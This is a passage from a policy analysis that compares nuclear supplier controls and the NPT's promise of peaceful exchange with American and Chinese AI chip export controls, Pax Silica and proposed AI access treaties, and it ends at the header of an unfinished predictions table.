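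The NSG held a "transparency seminar" in New York in 2009. It now issues a short explanation of every change to its control lists, and its chairs visit applicants, suppliers outside the group and other interested states each year. Larger outreach events lapsed after 2014, but Maletta and colleagues report that the group has been reviving them.

It is hard to say how much of this outreach is a response to critics, because it also helps the suppliers. Controls work better when more countries apply them. In 2015 the NSG's chair reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists, and that 15 of the group's outreach partners had fully aligned their systems with its rules. These countries learned how to apply the guidelines but gained no part in writing them. Maletta and colleagues see more opportunity than before for outsiders to contribute to some of the NSG's work, though they name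 no rule that changed as a result.

The group's openness is also fragile. Members normally issue a public statement after their annual plenary, but several times since 2022 they have been unable to agree on one. The cause was disputes among the members, which outside pressure for transparency could do little to resolve. Some chairs have instead posted information on their own page of the NSG's website.

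NSG members have also softened their language. When Argentina and Brazil chaired the group in recent years, both spoke of balancing non-proliferation against the effect of controls on countries' technological and industrial development. Members now commonly present the NSG as a body that makes peaceful trade easier, and its lists and guidelines as a service to all governments.

Developing parties to the treaty obtained fuller explanations of the NSG's conditions of supply, but the conditions became stricter. The NSG kept adding to them between 1992 and 2011, from full-scope safeguards to the additional protocol for enrichment and reprocessing. The one large relaxation, in 2008, was for India.

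The Non-Aligned states' objections may still have prevented stricter rules. The NSG has not adopted the Vienna Group's proposal to require an additional protocol for every new sale, perhaps partly because these states were certain to protest. However, Argentina and Brazil have no protocol and can each block a decision, which is enough to explain the result. A few sympathetic members with a vote have probably helped developing countries more on this issue than the statements of over a hundred governments outside the group.

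### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

Since 2021 China has taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto. Its resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", criticises export controls and the groups that coordinate them. The Assembly has adopted four versions, none of which binds governments. Maletta and colleagues give the votes on the first three.

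| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

The last column shows the rest of the UN's 193 members, which did not vote. Between 2021 and 2024, votes in favor rose by 27 while votes against did not change. Abstentions fell by eight and the number of states not voting fell by 19, so China seems to have gained more by bringing in governments that had stayed away than by winning over opponents. The 105 votes in favor in 2024 were still fewer than the number of Non-Aligned Movement members.

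China worked for those votes and raised the resolution in meetings with heads of state. At a Beijing summit in September 2024, China and 53 African countries issued a declaration pledging to support the resolution. The Assembly voted three months later.

The fourth version came this autumn. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that a Chinese official called at the UN in October for greater cooperation on the peaceful use of technology. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 31 October, Beijing time. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, also Beijing time. China's foreign ministry said that it had again passed with a high vote, but the account by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, includes no figures. It is therefore unclear whether support has kept rising.

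#### One right from three treaties

The resolutions draw on the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The two conventions ban their respective weapons for all parties. All three treaties promise their parties the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. In all three fields, exporters also coordinate their controls outside the treaty, so the same complaint arises.

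Joining the promises together let China gather states with different grievances. Under the 2021 resolution, the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views and published them in June 2022. In its reply, Egypt rejected making the additional protocol a condition of cooperation. Saudi Arabia opposed agreements outside the NPT that kept developing countries from technology they needed. Cuba and Iran brought up American and European sanctions in the wider debate. Disputes over sharing vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic had meanwhile intensified the argument under the biological convention.

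The combined claim is broader than the three treaties it draws on. The 2024 Beijing declaration calls the peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law on all countries". The NPT recognises such a right only for nuclear energy and only for its own parties, and the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions are similarly limited to biology and chemistry. A state's right to develop nuclear power therefore does not give it a right to computer chips.

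The words "all countries" are also hard to reconcile with the Non-Aligned demand that suppliers reserve nuclear trade for treaty members. If the right belongs to every country, India and Pakistan have it too, and joining the treaty gives a state no additional claim to that trade.

#### How the texts changed

The Assembly's criticism of controls became harsher. In 2021 and 2022 it noted with concern that undue restrictions "persist", the verb the Non-Aligned group also used at the 2026 review conference. By 2024 it described the restrictions as "increasing" and as including "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". It added that some states were using non-proliferation arrangements for this purpose.

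The resolution's demand on supplier groups became milder between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 it stated that the groups should be "transparent and open to participation by all states". In 2024 they needed only to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which a group can satisfy without admitting anyone. The Non-Aligned group kept the stronger demand in its 2025 working paper.

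China's proposals shrank in the same way. In 2022 it wanted states to negotiate in the Assembly a universal framework for export controls, and suggested setting up a group of experts or an open working group. Its 2024 position paper mentions neither. In that paper, China asks that developing countries have a guaranteed right to take part in making the rules. The only new step in the 2024 resolution is to encourage states to formulate "guiding principles as appropriate".

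A milder text is easier to vote for, particularly for governments that belong to a supplier group, which probably helps explain both the change and the rising support. China may also have been less interested in replacing the groups than in condemning particular controls, since it belongs to the NSG and would lose its veto there if a universal body took over.

#### The link to semiconductors

Several governments and commentators believe that China's main target is the American-led controls on semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. In their view, China raises the nuclear complaint mostly so that it can use the treaties' respectable language to present controls aimed at itself as harmful to developing countries.

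China challenged the American semiconductor controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 by requesting consultations. When its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, commented on the fourth resolution, he began with artificial intelligence and the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. He then condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain". In Xinhua's account, he did not mention nuclear energy.

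The timing fits less well, because the first resolution passed ten months before the United States imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022. But the United States was already restricting Chinese technology companies when the resolution passed, so China had a grievance of its own from the start.

Whether China's supporters have a case does not depend on China's motive. Egypt objected to the additional protocol long before anyone restricted advanced chips, and it would have the same objection if those restrictions ended. But China's sponsorship does affect how members of the supplier groups reply. In 2021 and 2022, they mostly defended their controls as a source of trust that makes trade possible. In 2024, more of them named China as the driving force and pointed to its policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to share technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. That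 policy may be a sound reason to restrict sales to China, but it does not address Egypt's objection.

#### How NSG members voted

NSG members split on the first three resolutions. Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa supported all three, while Mexico abstained. Pakistan, Jordan, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside the group but have declared that they follow its guidelines, also voted in favour. India, which has made the same declaration, abstained.

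Brazil and Argentina both abstained in 2022. Two years later Brazil, which was just finishing its term as chair of the NSG, voted in favour, while Argentina voted against. With Brazil's change, at least six of the group's 48 members supported a text that criticises groups like their own. Excluding Mexico and those six leaves 41 members, so at least 12 of the 53 votes against came from outside the NSG.

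Brazil moved towards China's text and Argentina moved away from it, although their nuclear interests are very similar. Both export nuclear technology, and both rely on ABACC rather than an additional protocol, so nuclear trade does not explain the split. Argentina switched after the election of Javier Milei, whose government aligned itself closely with the United States. For these two countries at least, the vote probably reflected relations with Washington and Beijing more than any experience of export controls.

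None of the resolutions has changed any condition of supply. China can block new NSG rules, but it cannot repeal existing ones without the other members' consent, even with a majority in the General Assembly. Still, the old complaint now has a powerful sponsor in China, and the Assembly votes on it regularly. The resolutions also extend a claim about reactors and nuclear fuel to other technologies, including AI, for which no treaty yet promises any exchange.

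## AI chip controls and proposed treaties that promise access

No AI treaty with a promise like Article IV's appears to be in force. A government that wants advanced chips has to deal with national export controls, mostly American. The United States also leads a non-binding coalition called Pax Silica, whose members speak of sharing AI technology with one another. Treaties that would offer chips in return for oversight are still proposals.

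### Who makes the chips

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips linked in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes those machines as a bottleneck.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that many steps in the AI chip supply chain had only one to three companies. Nearly all the key firms were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and several co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or cars.

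The United States imposed its first broad controls in October 2022, mainly to stop China from buying AI chips or building its own. According to Belfield, it acted largely alone at first, and other suppliers joined later, partly because they shared its concern about China and partly because they valued the alliance. The suppliers now coordinate controls on the chips and on what is needed to make them, including lithography machines, design software and advanced optics. Each government applies the controls under its own law, as NSG members do, but the suppliers have no common guidelines like the NSG's.

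The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation mainly to control chipmaking tools. It can control many chips by itself, because its "foreign direct product" rule extends American licensing to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan may therefore need a licence from Washington even if it never passes through the United States. No member of the NSG has had comparable power over the others' nuclear exports.

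### The tier rule of January 2025

In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to chip sales worldwide. It put close allies in the top tier, with few restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, in the bottom tier. Most countries fell in between and faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import. The rule also controlled some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

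The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that industry, as well as American partners and allies, had protested it. The government did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

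The buyers who objected to the tiers got their way within four months. Developing states have never won anything comparable from the nuclear suppliers. But in the chip case, American chip companies also opposed the tiers because they would have lost sales, and a new president had no attachment to his predecessor's policy. Without the companies' opposition and the change of president, the middle-tier governments' protests might have achieved little.

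### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still rent time on them over the internet. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were training models this way at data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice, effective three days later. The department's export control office presented the rule as closing a way round existing restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

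The main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in the department's unit of chip performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

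A second provision, with one exemption, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, even if no Chinese company will use them. The department cited the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Days earlier, news reports had alleged that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

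The exemption covers qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If an Indonesian cloud company orders 2,000 advanced chips for a data centre near Jakarta, the seller has to apply for an American licence, whereas if an American cloud company orders the same chips for the building next door, the seller normally only has to report the transaction. If the Indonesian company wants to rent most of its chips to a firm with a Chinese parent a year later, it needs a new licence, even though the chips stay in the same data centre.

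Nuclear suppliers also restrict what a buyer does with goods after delivery, but they rely on a promise from the buyer's government and on IAEA inspections. Under the chip controls, one supplier government sets the terms and enforces them itself by threatening to cut off future chips.

The exemption for American companies has no obvious counterpart in the nuclear conditions. It has some justification, because American courts and regulators can enforce rules against a company in Seattle more easily than against one in Jakarta. But an Indonesian company that has never had a Chinese customer still needs a licence, while its American competitor does not. The rule therefore helps American cloud companies win business in the five countries, whether or not the department intended it to.

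### China's draft controls

Chinese officials have long complained about controls like these, but on 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls of its own. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported that the draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26.

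Under a draft list of export controls, China would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that it could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading capabilities, or with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft names no models. The draft also lists some technologies for designing AI chips.

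The draft leaves developing countries two easy ways to use Chinese AI. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would also not apply to a customer who uses a model through a programming interface, but they would cover deploying a restricted model overseas. A bank in Kenya could therefore send questions to a restricted model running in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install the same model in a Kenyan data centre.

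China and the United States take opposite views of remote access because each has a different kind in mind. The American government treats renting chips as a way around its controls, because a customer can train almost anything on them. Querying a Chinese provider's model is convenient, but it leaves the customer dependent on the provider, which keeps the model and can end the service at any time.

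Any member of the NSG would recognise the commerce ministry's reasons. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "improper proliferation" while protecting normal technological exchange, and that it was not targeting any country. These aims are reasonable, but China has sponsored four General Assembly resolutions that criticise other governments' controls. China would now find it hard to argue that such controls are objectionable in themselves.

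Both governments have been more open than the NSG in inviting public comments. China accepted comments on its draft for a month, until 15 November. The United States is accepting them until 19 January 2027, although its rule is already in force. Neither government has to change anything in response, but a foreign company or government that objects has a published text, an address and a deadline. No recipient state had these when the NSG wrote its 2011 criteria on enrichment.

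### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a meeting in Washington in December 2025. Elcano lists its founders as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. India signed two months later, and the European Union followed on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean counts 24 countries besides the EU and Taiwan (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

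In the coalition's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest thing to a promise of access that any group of chip suppliers has signed, but it is much weaker than Article IV. "Endeavor" is a weaker commitment than Article IV's "undertake to facilitate". More importantly, Article IV gives its rights to every party to the treaty, while the declaration never defines a trusted partner, so a government could sign it, be refused chips and have no provision to cite.

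The Pax Silica signatories also stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules. Pax Silica has no common control list or agreed conditions of supply, so it is not yet an AI supplier club. It also includes many states that mainly buy chips, such as India and the Philippines, whereas the nuclear groups admit only states able to supply.

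Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They agreed on a framework for identifying sensitive technologies, called for stronger enforcement of national controls and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on AI security.

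A shared way of identifying sensitive technologies could start a common list, as the Zangger Committee's memoranda did in the 1970s, but the framework is much looser than the Zangger test of whether equipment is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. It covers technologies whose loss could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, and also those that could create "undue economic leverage", which might describe almost any valuable technology. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, so the smaller group lacks the home governments of ASML and TSMC.

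American officials have been open about their commercial aims. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default". According to New India Abroad, he also told a congressional committee that the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would be "forced to depend on those who do". A developing country could cite that dependence as its reason for objecting.

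China's state press criticized the San Francisco signatories much as the Non-Aligned states have criticized the NSG. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called them an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries could not define AI governance for everyone. The charge of exclusion fits them less well than it fit the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s. Four of the ten signatories (India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has led the nuclear complaint, though they are richer or more powerful than most of its members.

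Membership does not guarantee access either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same date as the American press release about the new rule. That rule makes Singaporean companies wait for licences, as it does companies from Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. None of those four countries was on the June list of Pax Silica members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

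Bean supports the coalition but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far. One exception is a pilot project in Panama to improve ports and customs. Planners intend to extend it to India and to Indonesia, which is not a member. Bean notes that the project's real-time cargo tracking could also help governments enforce export controls on chips. A developing country that accepted the aid might then be helping a supplier enforce those controls.

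### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal is the most detailed of those modelled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest AI models and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would back the agency. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state not found compliant under this system.

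To qualify, a government would have to regulate the companies that train the largest models on its territory. The laws that Belfield draws on set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A company planning to exceed it would notify its government before training, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The agency would monitor whether the system worked, at first by comparing published documents and later perhaps by inspecting data centres.

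The controls on chips would come in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, which could reveal their location or limit how many a user can link together.
4. The parties withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

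The third phase could include remote enforcement. A chip would have to keep receiving signed approvals from another party, and without them it would slow down or stop. This would make stolen chips useless. It would also let a supplier switch off chips that the buyer had paid for, a stronger form of the fuel cut-offs that developing states feared in 1980.

The table compares the proposal with the NPT and with Pax Silica.

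| | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement | Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1970 | Proposal | Signed, but non-binding |
| What members accept | No nuclear weapons, and inspection, for most parties | Regulation of the largest models, tracking of chips and outside monitoring | No specific duty |
| What members get | The right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" | Permission to import advanced chips in quantity | An effort to give "trusted partners" access |
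| Who checks | The IAEA | An International AI Agency | No one |
| What outsiders face | Sales only under safeguards | No large purchases of advanced chips until they comply | No stated consequence |

Belfield presents the agreement as an analogue of Article III, but it is stricter because the buyer's whole regulatory system would have to pass, not just the goods sold. That is closer to the NSG's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards than to the NPT. Unlike the NSG, Belfield would write the condition into the proposed treaty, so states would know it before they joined.

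The agreement also offers less than Article IV. A compliant state would gain permission to buy chips, but no supplier would have a duty to sell them or help pay for them. Belfield instead gives the agency a second task of sharing the benefits of AI, for example by building up skills and computing infrastructure. The proposal does not say how much money would be provided for this or by whom. A country that could not afford a data centre would take on the duties of membership and receive little in return.

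Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling and would probably antagonise China, which is likely to remain outside the agency at first. Critics might also attack it, as they have attacked the NPT, for "setting up an unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, could resent limits on their access.

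Supporters of such a treaty reply that strict export controls already exist and will continue, so a treaty would at least show excluded states how to get them lifted. This is right for China, because present American rules don't set out any safety measures that would qualify it for the best chips. It is also a fair point for Indonesia, whose companies now need licences but haven't been told what would end the requirement. But the argument depends on the suppliers keeping their present power. The United States dropped the worldwide tiers within four months of issuing them, so a developing country might reasonably prefer to wait for the next change of policy rather than accept permanent monitoring.

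### Certification and funding proposals

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify governments. Belfield compares this with the International AI Agency, which would monitor individual companies and data centres. Certification would be less intrusive, since a country's own regulators would do most of the checking. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, and Belfield notes that none of these is backed by a non-proliferation treaty. But under the proposal, governments would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified states, and could also restrict exports of specialised hardware to them. A state that failed certification could therefore lose access to chips, much as it would under the Secure Chips Agreement.

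French proposals have concentrated on money. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, took up three recommendations from a national commission on AI: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a World AI Organisation to set binding standards, and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The mechanism would address a lack of money, which is the first obstacle for most of these countries, as it is with nuclear medicine and farm projects. But a country such as Indonesia would also need an American licence for the chips.

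### How developing states have responded

The countries named in the November rule responded cautiously. Ang (2026) collected the first replies in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their link with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington. A Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia had begun checking whether imported chips had left the country. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

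None of these statements claims a right to the chips or accuses the United States of discrimination. The contrast with Non-Aligned positions on nuclear technology is sharpest for Indonesia. In May 2026 its delegate, speaking for the Non-Aligned group, called on the NPT review conference to reject "any restrictions" on the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Six months later, Indonesia faced a restriction on chips that its companies were trying to buy, and its government asked industry for its views.

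One explanation is that Indonesia can cite Article IV in the nuclear case but has nothing similar to cite for chips. Another is that all four governments hope for licences and have little to gain from a public quarrel, particularly after a smuggling scandal that embarrassed the region. Bloc statements also tend to be more forceful than national ones, because no single member has to bear the consequences. These were also first replies, and the governments may object more strongly once they see how many licences Washington refuses.

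China has come closest to applying the language of Article IV to AI, through its resolutions on peaceful uses and its 2024 declaration with African states. The AI summits have produced more modest requests. Bean cites the declaration from the February 2026 summit in India as evidence that developing countries want training in programming, engineering and AI, which suppliers can provide without exporting chips.

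India itself wanted more than training. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of the summit it hosted, sooner than Bhandari (2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*) had thought likely.

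## What the nuclear record predicts for an AI supplier club

No AI supplier club yet operates alongside a treaty that promises access, so nobody can test the Non-Aligned argument on a real case. A hypothetical case shows which of the argument's five premises would carry over to chips. The nuclear record also supports six predictions about how such a club would fare, some much more strongly than others.

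### An invented case

Suppose 150 states have joined an AI treaty. Every party reports its largest training runs and lets an international agency monitor its big data centres. In return, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible access to beneficial AI, a phrase the drafters borrowed from Article IV. The treaty also bars parties from selling more than 10,000 advanced chips to any data centre that the agency does not monitor.

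Twelve chip-making states then meet on their own. They believe smaller clusters have become dangerous, so they agree to require a licence for any order above 1,000 chips and to refuse one whenever they doubt the buyer. Velia, a developing country with a clean record at the agency, orders 5,000 chips for a national data centre to serve its hospitals and universities. The suppliers refuse because they fear the chips will end up with a company they distrust. That same month, they waive the new rule for Karst, a military ally that never joined the treaty and admits no inspectors. Karst gets 8,000 chips, a sale the treaty itself allows.

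Velia, Karst and the treaty are imaginary, but real proposals contain similar parts. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for an international consensus on managing computing power and chips, partly to promote "equitable and controllable access". *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes combining safety regulation, a duty to share the benefits of AI, and export controls on states that stay outside. The twelve suppliers reverse those export controls by refusing a member and supplying an outsider.

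Under the first premise, Velia has a general claim to help, much as a party has under Article IV, but no claim to these 5,000 chips. Its position is weaker than that of a state seeking a reactor, because the treaty promises access to AI, which a supplier can provide without shipping hardware. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised use of finished models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash, but not chips as such. A country that wants to own chips should therefore seek a treaty that explicitly promises them.

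The second premise holds, because the suppliers have replaced the treaty's limit with one a tenth as high and added their own judgement of the buyer. They would have a better answer if the treaty had used only the phrase "large quantities", as Belfield's proposed agreement does, because they could then say that they interpreted it as 1,000.

The third premise also holds, because Velia had no part in setting the limit. The suppliers would probably reply that AI develops too fast for 150 governments to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for its draft treaty. The treaty's executive council would start with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. That is a reasonable case for speed in an emergency,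 but Velia would still have no more say over the limit than Egypt had over the NSG's criteria for enrichment sales.

On the fourth premise, Velia has a stronger complaint than the Non-Aligned states had about India's exception. India opened its civilian plants to inspectors and made further promises, while Karst gave nothing. The limit was meant to keep dangerous clusters out of unsupervised hands, but Karst's cluster will be unsupervised, while Velia's would have been supervised.

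The fifth premise is the least certain. Velia could still get AI by renting computing abroad, buying older chips or downloading a free model, but it would lose control over its data, its costs and whether the service continues. Unlike the governments that complain about nuclear refusals without citing any, Velia could document part of this loss by publishing the price it was quoted for the chips beside the cost of renting the same computing for five years.

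### How chips differ from nuclear material

Belfield compares training a large AI model to enriching uranium, because both put a scarce input through an expensive process that outsiders can monitor. The comparison is useful for designing controls, but seven differences between AI and uranium affect how buyers are likely to respond to those controls.

Chips are general-purpose goods, and a bank, a hospital and a weapons laboratory may all want the same one. O'Keefe considers this the most glaring flaw in the comparison, since highly enriched uranium has far fewer harmless uses. A chip rule therefore affects many more honest buyers than a rule on centrifuge parts, and more of them will object. It also costs the sellers more, so some of the best-placed objectors will be companies inside the supplier states.

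Chip thresholds also go out of date, whereas nuclear limits rest on physics that does not change. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, but they acknowledge that better algorithms will make a model trained at the limit more capable each year. They would also require monitoring wherever someone gathers more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule of November 2026 starts at roughly 750. Physics does not determine either figure. Better algorithms give suppliers a reason to lower a limit, while better chips give them a reason to raise it, because chips that were once advanced become ordinary products. Each revision gives buyers another chance to object.

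No inspectorate exists for AI. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the IAEA's authority depends on physical checks, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and no equivalent checks exist for an AI model's capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chip export controls rely on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips, detect resale through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. A compliant buyer therefore has no certificate to prove its compliance, which gives a nervous supplier more reason to refuse the sale.

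Some buyers might therefore welcome inspection, though Brazil and Egypt have resisted the stronger form of nuclear inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many users in countries the United States restricts for fear of diversion would want a way to prove they are keeping to their licences. Providing one would take time. Belfield notes that governments agreed the IAEA's model inspection agreement only about thirteen years after the agency was founded. AI companies also have a motive to oppose inspections, because they have trade secrets to protect. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons convention for the same reason.

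Very few firms supply advanced chips. According to a count that Belfield cites, each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, compared with one to three at many steps in the chip supply chain. Iran found a Russian supplier when German and Ukrainian companies withdrew from its power station project, but Velia would have no comparable alternative. Chips are also hard to stockpile, because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within months or years. Both facts make a refusal more damaging and strengthen the buyer's complaint.

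Remote rental, by contrast, reduces what a refused buyer loses, because a country can use a foreign data centre over the internet, whereas it would need a power line to use a foreign reactor. Rental also lets suppliers claim that they have kept their promise. But the buyer still depends on the owner of the chips, and the November rule shows that a government can restrict rental too. Objectors may shift their complaints from the sale of chips to the terms of rental.

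Downloadable Chinese models also reduce the effect of a supplier club's refusal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone with enough chips can run a published model, whereas someone with a published bomb design still needs plutonium. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone may download, took about four times as much computing to train as Scher and colleagues would allow. Such models weaken a club's leverage and may make small buyers less inclined to protest, but they are less help to a country that wants to train large models of its own.

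Finally, the present AI controls target a rival as well as dangerous uses. The NSG's seven founders included both superpowers, which agreed on little except that no more states should have the bomb. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that AI has no such basis for agreement yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that all nations share an interest in keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but they also want states to use AI to become more competitive. A buyer that suppliers turn away cannot easily tell which of these aims explains the refusal.

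American diplomacy adds to that suspicion. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* reported on a draft American letter warning the signatories of Pax Silica and a related statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. Objections are likely to grow when access depends on choosing a side, and China has good reason to sponsor them. Buyers may also gain some bargaining power, since two blocs want their signatures.

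### Forecasting from one regime

There are good reasons not to forecast from the nuclear record. In two of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reasoning from a single case. We can't know how the record would have looked without India's test in the 1970s or Iraq in the 1990s. France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards explains much of the NSG's long pause, and a different French government might have chosen otherwise. Apparent patterns in how supplier groups behave may therefore only reflect the choices of a few governments.

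The order of events also differs. The NPT came before the supplier groups, so developing states could say that exporters had changed the terms after those states joined. In AI, broad chip controls have been in place since 2022 without a treaty. States that negotiate one will know about the controls and can try to bargain them away or write limits on them into the text. Suppliers may also learn from the nuclear record and behave differently. O'Keefe, for instance, wants likely recipients to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

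Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings even if the two technologies are not alike. That defence is sound, but it supports warnings better than predictions. A prediction from this record should come with its conditions and an account of what would prove it wrong.

The biological and chemical weapons conventions, like Article IV, promise the "fullest possible exchange", and exporters in these fields coordinate their controls through the Australia Group. Developing states make much the same complaint about those controls, so its cause cannot be something peculiar to reactors. The complaint evidently arises even when the controls predate the treaty, since exporters formed the Australia Group in 1985, eight years before the chemical convention opened for signature.

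Maletta and colleagues say the biological dispute in particular has grown more heated. The biological convention, unlike the chemical one, has no inspectorate. This fits the idea that buyers and suppliers quarrel more when nobody can verify compliance, but the argument over Covid vaccines explains the difference at least as well.

The three treaties are hardly independent tests, because they share their central phrase and many of the same governments take the same sides in each. Comparing them adds a little confidence that complaints will recur and that parties will care about what they receive. The comparison doesn't help predict waivers, because the India exception is the only formal waiver in this record.

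### Six predictions

All six predictions assume that a treaty promises access and that a smaller group of suppliers coordinates its own export rules. In the table, high confidence means roughly a four in five chance of being right, moderate means about two in three, and low means slightly better than even. These odds are judgements, since nobody can calculate them from a single regime.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
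|---|---|---|
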